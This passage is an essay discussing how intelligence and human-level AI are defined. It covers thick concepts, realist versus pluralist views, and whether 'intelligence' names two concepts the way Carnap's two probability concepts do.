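Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that the choice of a definition could ever be purely technical. They call intelligence a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is also a thick concept, because a doctor who calls a patient healthy is describing the patient's body and saying that it is in good condition. Defining intelligence likewise requires deciding which behaviour is worth having.

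They find such decisions throughout definitions of human-level AI. OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work, so it leaves out looking after one's own children. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which an AI has a few months to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000. Meredith Morris's team at Google DeepMind wanted to include things people value besides money but left out physical tasks. Steve Wozniak's test is to walk into an average American home and make coffee. A system could pass some of these tests and fail others without anybody being wrong about the facts.

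Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider these value judgments a flaw, but they object to hiding them and want more people than the staff of a few companies to have a say in them. That seems fair, but not every claim about intelligence is a matter of opinion. Once people have decided that making coffee counts toward intelligence, whether a robot can make it is a question of fact.

Klotz (2026) goes further in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, arguing that to call something intelligent is to judge how it handles particular situations, not to identify a property of its mind. He adds that people measure a species' success by technology and control over nature, which human intelligence is good at producing, and then conclude that intelligence is the key to success. Measured by survival instead, horseshoe crabs are more successful than *Homo sapiens*, having lasted over 450 million years, about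 1,500 times as long.

That comparison is uneven because it sets a whole group of related genera against a single species. Klotz also admits that biological success can be measured in other ways, such as by total mass or geographic range. But he is right that the winner depends on the goal.

His claim about properties is less convincing. When people call a colleague intelligent, they may be praising how she handled last week's meeting, but they also expect her to cope with next week's. That expectation would make no sense unless something about her lasted from one situation to the next. Whatever lasts is still a fact about her, even though it may be a mixture of many abilities and may not help her in unfamiliar situations.

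### One intelligence or many?

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disagreements about AI to different conceptions of intelligence that researchers seldom state. *Realists* think a single universal process makes things intelligent, that science can discover it, and that we can rank minds by how closely they approximate it. *Pluralists* think there are many such processes, each of which makes sense only in its own setting, and that ranking different kinds of mind is impossible or meaningless.

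Desert ants illustrate the dispute. An ant finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. This works on open sand but would fail in a forest full of obstacles, where landmarks are more useful. A realist says ants and people have different solutions to the same problem of planning a route. A pluralist answers that the ant has no such problem, and that human observers have read it into the ant's behaviour.

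When larger AI models do better on many tasks at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers optimising for particular benchmarks.

Oldenburg and colleagues mention in a note that their realism combines two separable claims: that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. Someone could accept the first and reject the second by holding that memory, reasoning and spatial ability are all real capacities with no single capacity underlying them. John Horn held roughly this view of human abilities.

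Separating the claims also makes it harder to place Legg and Hutter, whom Oldenburg and colleagues use as an example of realism. They are realists about the scale, because their formula assumes that one can add up success in different environments. They need not be realists about the mechanism, since the formula does not assume that a single process produces that success.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own setting is intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Reserving "intelligence" for flexible behaviour in unfamiliar settings avoids this problem, but that is also a choice about how to use the word.

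### Does "intelligence" name two things?

Carnap concluded that many of his colleagues who seemed to disagree about probability were using the word for two different concepts. One is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and the other is how often something happens in the long run. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time but you have never seen it before, the probability of heads is one half in the first sense and 80% in the second, and both statements are true. Chen reports that Carnap found no broader concept that covered both.

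The goal-based definition and the empirical concept seem to be related in much the same way. The first is about how well an agent achieves goals, and the second is about where someone stands among other people. A drug that made everybody equally better at planning would raise human intelligence in the first sense but not in the second, because everyone would keep their place. Two people who disagreed about whether the drug made people more intelligent could therefore both be right.

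Chen discusses Carnap's two concepts of probability but doesn't seriously consider that intelligence might be similar. He wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we compare two machines or two people, since otherwise one word would stand for two concepts. He grants that this happens elsewhere without much harm. Computer scientists use "complexity" for both the time an algorithm takes and the number of layers in a neural network. He wants a single concept mainly so that he can compare people with machines, which is a reason to look for one but not evidence that it exists.

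Wang distinguishes human intelligence, artificial intelligence, and a general concept that covers both. He argues that psychologists use "intelligence" mainly to study differences between people, so they take for granted what all people share, such as limited time and knowledge and the ability to learn.

If Wang is right, the psychologists' concept is a special case of the general one, and the two are more closely related than Carnap's two concepts of probability. This seems plausible for the abilities that tests measure, since reasoning and learning help people achieve their goals. It doesn't work for g itself, because a ranking within a group isn't a small amount of some more general ability.
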